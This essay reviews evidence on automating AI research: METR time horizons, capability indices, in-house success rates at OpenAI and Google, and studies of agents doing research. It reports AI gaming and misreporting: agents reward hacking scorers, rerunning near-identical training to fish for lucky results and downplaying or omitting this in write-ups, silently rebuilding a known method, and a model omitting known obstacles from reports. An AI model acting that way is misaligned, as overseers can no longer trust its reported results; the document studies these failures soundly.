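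Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because a unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, while a large experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a larger share of their money on computing as its unit price fell, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at their scale rose, and companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose price is rising presumably can't replace it with labour.

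The disagreement is over whether small experiments are informative enough. Eth and Davidson think they often could be. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run, stop unpromising runs early and get more out of each result. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that any given experiment needs. The objection is that more efficient software also makes the best models more advanced, and a test on a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about one many generations later.

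The data are too limited to show which of the two specifications is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a 2024 press report about OpenAI to assume it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true ratio was different from a third but constant, the estimates would be unaffected. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

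That ratio looks doubtful even for 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They suggest a better test, in which a company gives teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track how they divide their computing power and how much of their research budget goes to capital instead of staff.

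### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, ask whether AI progress would now speed up with no growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

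$$\underbrace{\text{efficiency from effort}}_{\text{the returns to research}} \times \text{effort from capability} \times \text{capability from efficiency} > 1$$

Automated research forms a loop in which research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort.

They set the first term to 1, which corresponds to $r = 1$, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third to 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training computing power. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The second term must therefore exceed $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would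 hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

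or about 9% per point. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the loop would have to be about three and a half times as strong.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which measure of algorithmic progress is used. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

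The loop is probably getting stronger. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and a point of improvement helps researchers more now than it did when models could barely write a working program. For example, Cunningham and colleagues say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calibration also leaves out a slower loop, in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips.

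The feedback loop might also weaken. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would help less once the supply of chips stopped growing. But developers may have found improvements of that kind only because they were building ever larger models, in which case automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds.

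### Acceleration in some skills and not others

For automated research to speed itself up, models only need to improve at the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress doesn't include the broad ones. Models could get better at AI research at an increasing rate while their usefulness in, say, running a hospital improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all capabilities, and expect it to appear in tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as programming and mathematics.

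The same unevenness could stop the loop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each initially using half of the total computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the part that is holding progress back.

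Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly and the harvest jumps, but a person with a ladder still has to pick the higher apples. A burst of improvements by AI agents is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. It would be stronger evidence if each new model could also make improvements that were out of reach for the last one.

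An acceleration that began in narrow skills might still spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing only for its benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would improve skills unrelated to AI research.

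## How skill at software and research is measured

Evaluators can't easily tell a burst of easy improvements from a lasting acceleration unless they know whether each new model can do work the last one couldn't. To find out, they have to compare models released years apart, but most benchmarks don't last long enough for that. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models ace a test soon after it appears, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores they can't compare with the old ones.

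Early tests of research skill also used separate scales. OpenAI tested models on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle in MLE-bench, and on reproducing published AI papers from scratch in PaperBench. METR's RE-Bench contained open-ended research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. In March 2025, METR put RE-Bench and two sets of software tasks on a common scale, the time each task takes a person.

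### From task times to a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or computer security with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

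METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. One way to write this curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half whatever the value of $\beta$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Solving for it gives

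$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$ has an 80% horizon of one hour. Its predicted chance of success is 94% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Because the success rate falls gradually with task length, a moderate gain in reliability requires a much shorter task.

The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart on a flatter curve. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is nearly 11, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.58. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a typical ratio of about five.

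If Opus 4.5's curve held at the extremes, the model would complete more than a fifth of 40-hour tasks but be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Even when a program can check the answer, rerunning an agent with a 50% success rate helps less often than one might expect, because the agent may fail the same tasks every time. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Repeated attempts would help only with the rest.

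### What an hour means on this scale

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Several short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel.

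The hours are also based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who have to find out things that regular employees already know. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced engineer's daily work.

The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The original paper rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Second Thoughts quotes METR's estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the set. METR later found that agents also do substantially worse when the whole result is judged, not just the part a program can check.

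Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these limits, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He also calls the group of people METR timed "exceedingly small" and biased. His criticism is fair when people use the chart to predict when office work will be automated. It is less damaging to the narrower claim that models have become much better at well-defined software tasks, which the method was designed to test.

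The measure becomes hard to interpret at very long time horizons. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR's tasks don't involve extended exchanges with people, so they can't distinguish the two.

### From two seconds to a working week

The series begins with GPT-2, which had even odds on tasks that take a person about two seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the later values in this table:

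| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last entry comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, both from a report by The Information. In March 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. Doubling every seven months means the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means it grows about tenfold.

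METR needed new tasks for the update because the old ones had become too easy for models. Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, stressed that this estimate is extremely noisy.

METR had enlarged the set only that January, and had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 long tasks (METR, 2026). METR soon described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in a progress report (2026). When it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set has much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*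 (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Much of the added length is estimated, since few people will spend weeks on a task to time it.

Cheating also makes the measurement less certain. An agent may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and changes a score only after several people have reviewed the suspicious run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so a strong agent's passes need checking.

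When there are few long tasks, each of these decisions can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a set has only six tasks of about 40 hours, and an agent passes three. With $\beta = 1$, those tasks alone give a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If reviewers count one pass as a failure because the agent cheated, the success rate drops to a third and the horizon to 20 hours. If they discard the run instead, the rate is two in five and the horizon is about 27 hours. METR's real estimates also use shorter tasks, which reduces the effect, but the shorter tasks provide little information about performance on 40-hour tasks.

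The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

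If every task really took people twice as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

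### Research without a simple pass mark

The time horizon depends on automatic scoring, which misses much of research judgement. METR's November update includes two kinds of task meant to capture more of it. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rate the designs. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a bad design can look convincing until someone tries to draw conclusions from its results.

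Press accounts differ on how well the models did. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. The bar may be a minimum standard of quality that a design could meet without being useful to METR, but neither account explains this. By either account, models are much weaker at designing evaluations than at coding, though Newsroom America's also implies rapid improvement.

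In the other kind of task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Although philosophy has little to do with training language models, a researcher reading a colleague's proposal also has to judge an argument that no program can check.

Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Expert opinion is slow to collect, and experts may disagree or raise their standards as models improve. The update's full title includes the claim that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

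METR has also tried measuring research skill in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this measure reflects partial progress. The budget includes the computing power used for experiments as well as the cost of running the agent.

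The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or about \$2,400 at \$150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

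Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to \$10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from \$0 to \$3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

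The trial is closer to research than a coding test is, because an agent has to choose what to try and its bad choices count against it. But someone else chose the goal, and success is measured by time. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, so the exact dollar figures matter less than the difference between the older and newer models.

### Measures of breadth

None of these tests measures whether a system can do anything outside AI research. A system that writes excellent training code and designs good experiments might have the longest time horizon on METR's chart even if it can't read a contract, plan a building or deal with a customer.

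Measuring horizons separately in other fields would show the gap. METR did this in a 2025 comparison and found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50-minute horizon on software when it could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles that people often solve in a few minutes. The imagined research system would have a very long horizon in one field and very short ones in the others, but the comparison would show this difference only for fields METR had tested.

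The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale for models that took different tests, would be much less informative about such a system. It relies on another logistic curve:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Each model has only one $C$, so a system that scores 95% on an AI research benchmark and 5% on an equally difficult law benchmark gets the same $C$ as a system that scores 50% on both.

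The imagined system's ECI would depend on which benchmarks went into the index. A mix with a lot of programming and mathematics would overstate its general capability. In its study of progress since 2024, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It also wanted more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

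OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has recently grown at a similar rate to Epoch's. It has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's figures, partly because the rule was derived from models that METR had already measured.

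Tests based on paid work cover more of the economy. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals in many occupations compare a model's documents and other work products with a person's. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, including design and video work. A system good only at AI research would do badly on both, except on some software tasks.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026 with the aim of replacing GDPval, tests agents on longer jobs in 11 fields, including chip design, software, finance and law. Each job has a limit of eight hours, and an agent may have to search thousands of files for what it needs. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, gives these results for the leading models:

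| Model | GDPx score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in certain fields. Astra would have come first if the scores had excluded computer security, biology and alignment.

If the 11 fields counted equally, a system that scored 100% in one and zero in the other ten would get 9.1% overall, about the same as Astra. The total therefore doesn't show whether a system is a specialist or a broad model that usually fails. Scores for each field would show the difference, but only if one of the fields included AI research.

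### Shorter horizons on real work

In November 2026, Naam compared the benchmark trend with AI agents' success on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given them. He calculated that the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

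He then used ECI scores to estimate the task lengths that the benchmark trend would predict. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real tasks. By the same comparison, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

If AI were improving as fast on real work as on the benchmarks, it would make up a factor of 33 in about a year and a half, or roughly five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that progress on real work is much slower, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far less between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

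OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Between March and October, OpenAI estimates, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these count as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one can draw METR's curve through each pair of results:

| In-house horizon, rough fit | March | October | Implied doubling time |
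|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

So Naam's conclusion about slow growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50%, the models' performance on real work at OpenAI improved almost as fast as on the benchmark. If the curve is right, the models became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But a curve with two points is weak evidence, and the 80% values lie far below the task lengths in the data. The Decoder noticed a similar pattern in METR's results for Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. But over the whole series, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

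The main reply to Naam is that the hours may not be comparable. METR's hours are based on how long a capable newcomer would take, and Naam himself reports estimates that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimate task lengths for their own experienced staff, this difference in speed could account for up to a factor of ten. That would leave gaps of only about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or roughly two doublings, though they could be considerably larger because ten is the upper end of the estimate.

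His predictions for the benchmark are also extrapolated from another index, at task lengths where METR's own measurements had become unreliable. The longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart that he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, or 15 times his figure for OpenAI. This comparison is also unfair, because it sets an older Anthropic model against newer models at OpenAI, but it shows how much of the 33 depends on the extrapolation.

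Benchmarks are better for measuring change over time because every model can attempt the same tasks. Inside a company, people may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. They may also learn which tasks to avoid, which would raise it. According to the Russian report, OpenAI itself warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate. METR publishes its data and code, so ErnestScribbler could redo its analysis, but outsiders studying real work at OpenAI and Google have only the figures those companies release.

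The in-house figures are still more relevant to how much research AI can take over today, because they include the vague requests, old code and unreliable tools that benchmark designers try to remove. Even so, a single in-house horizon combines very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

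## Whether AI research can be automated without general intelligence

OpenAI's agents may do badly at some kinds of research work only because OpenAI hasn't trained them enough on it. If so, the company could train them on each kind in turn and end up with a system that does all of AI research but not much else. Or the low success rates may have a common cause, such as poor planning, that training on particular tasks wouldn't remove. Fixing that cause might produce a system that is good at most other work too.

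### Two positions

One position is that a model could do AI research without general ability. Most of the work is writing software and running experiments, a program can often score the results, and developers can train models on whatever a program can score. They could therefore train a model to do AI research without teaching it law or medicine. This conclusion follows only if the parts of research that no program can score are unnecessary or can be turned into work that a program can score, a premise that people rarely state.

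The opposing position is that a system able to do all of AI research would already be general, or could quickly learn other work. It would have to choose questions, plan over weeks, notice when an approach has failed, and report its results reliably enough for others to build on them. People use the same abilities to run a business or investigate a crime. The gap between automated research and AGI would therefore close once research was fully automated, which is when the difference would matter. Erdil and Barnett's claim that research requires many different abilities supports this argument.

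This second argument depends on judgement being one ability, but it may be many. A chess master's sense of a promising move comes from thousands of games and doesn't make her a good doctor. A researcher's sense of a promising experiment might come from thousands of experiments and be of little use elsewhere.

The two positions also overlap. Someone who thinks full automation requires general intelligence can still accept that a system with very uneven abilities might do nine tenths of the research.

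### How much of the work is software

The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). Most also expected that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 suggests that some engineering is harder to automate than this implies. Although the success rate of the company's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, it still depended heavily on the kind of work. The rates in this table come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

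| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, so they may include some of the narrower tasks in the other rows.

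The agents did worst at two kinds of software, training environments and the inference and serving code that runs finished models for users. They did better at analysis, which seems to require more judgement. So even if AI research is mostly software, agents won't necessarily do it well. The table doesn't show that they have good judgement either, because somebody had already chosen the analysis tasks for them.

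Agents did much better at engineering in an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 to spend on running the model, credits for renting chips, and access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the surrounding software, which people had to patch. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

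The two sets of results may differ because the agents in the experiment built small projects from scratch, while OpenAI's agents often had to make changes that worked with a large existing system.

### When a program can score the result

The best evidence that AI research can be automated without general intelligence comes from research with a well-defined target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models.

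Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes to train the small model on one chip. A separate program then measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. The program took the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve the score on one of them got zero overall. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

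For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains largely held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and random variation in their scores had a standard deviation of two points, the best-scoring one would look about five points better than it was. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven behaviours, where none scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities.

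Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents don't seem to need a person to tell them where to start on this kind of problem. But they mostly searched among known techniques. When the task was to reduce flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach based on published work.

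People had already done much of the difficult thinking when they chose the ten behaviours and built the tests. Those choices mattered because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark didn't work well elsewhere. METR's results suggest that models are still much weaker at designing such tests than at coding. If so, people will still have to create tests for research that has none for some time.

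A score helped less in InnovationEval, a test that Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a problem that a team of human researchers had recently solved. The models had to improve on a strong existing method for training a language model after its main training. The human solution, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip.

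On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after equal running time and excluded gains from lucky reruns, the figure fell to 15%. That remaining gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, which the researchers excluded. Most of these were also reruns of an unchanged method. In InnovationEval, people had to go through the submissions to find out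 what had happened, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Agents also fell short when they knew the method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, nor did Fable 5 when given the full text. The agents therefore had trouble making a good idea work as well as finding one.

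InnovationEval is evidence against the claim that a score is enough to make research automatable. But it covers only one paper, and its result may understate what the model underlying Fable 5 could do. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and those limits may have applied in Epoch AI's test. Owen and Bye also say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

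The difference between the two studies is probably partly due to how quickly an agent could learn whether an idea worked. Half-hour training runs let the agents try many known fixes for an obvious weakness. Finding something new that improves an already strong method is harder. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### Judgement about open questions

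The two conference papers tested the agents on research with no score to improve. One was about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about finding a way to detect when a model that reads tables of data encounters data unlike those it learned from. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

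The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work, although it had about 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

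Automated reviewers had identified many of the same weaknesses. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never restarted with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also exceeded the conference's page limit, despite instructions about length.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. Sol had the opposite budget problem, spending all \$3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had similar faults.

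The experiment covered only two questions, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who designed the experiment are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they acknowledge. But their criticisms are specific, and they published much of the material for others to check.

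OpenAI's staff also still do most of the work of finding ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pre-training (a model's main training) credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of its November report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another reported having the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

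Credit is hard to assign after a long conversation, and researchers may overestimate their own contribution. Still, the accounts are consistent with the failed conference papers, because agents can make useful changes to a project whose direction someone else has chosen. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Whether research judgement needs breadth

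These results support the premise that full automation needs judgement, planning and reliability. They are weaker evidence that a system with those abilities would be general, because neither InnovationEval nor the conference papers tested whether an agent with more knowledge of other fields would have done better.

Some of the failures do look general. Misjudging how much time is left would spoil a legal case as easily as an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues also cite work by Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and still hadn't improved after 30 attempts, so trouble learning from one's own failures evidently isn't confined to AI research. But a general weakness could be fixed for AI research alone. A company might train agents to manage long research projects and find that they were no better at managing anything else.

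To train research judgement directly, developers need a way to score it. A reliable automated reviewer could provide that score. The automated reviewers in the experiment consistently rejected the agents' final drafts, which suggests that models may recognise bad research better than they avoid producing it. But this is weak evidence that the reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the outside reviewing tools also recommended accepting some early drafts.

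A bad reviewer could also make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-supervise questions could contain systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss. Training against a reviewer with the same blind spots would reward convincing mistakes. People caught the inflated claims in InnovationEval, but they had a score and a published method for comparison. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, the company found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

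To help settle the question, developers could train a model's judgement on AI research alone, then test it on long projects in unrelated fields. If its judgement improved as much in those fields as in AI research, research judgement would look like part of a general ability. If it improved only in AI research, a specialist system would look much more feasible.

### Abilities that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which may suggest that AI research skill requires general ability. In 2023, David Ilić applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for common causes behind human test scores, to the results of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the differences in performance.

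In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported one main dimension of general capability and a smaller one that he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Models with high Claudiness were better at working as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general capability would suggest.

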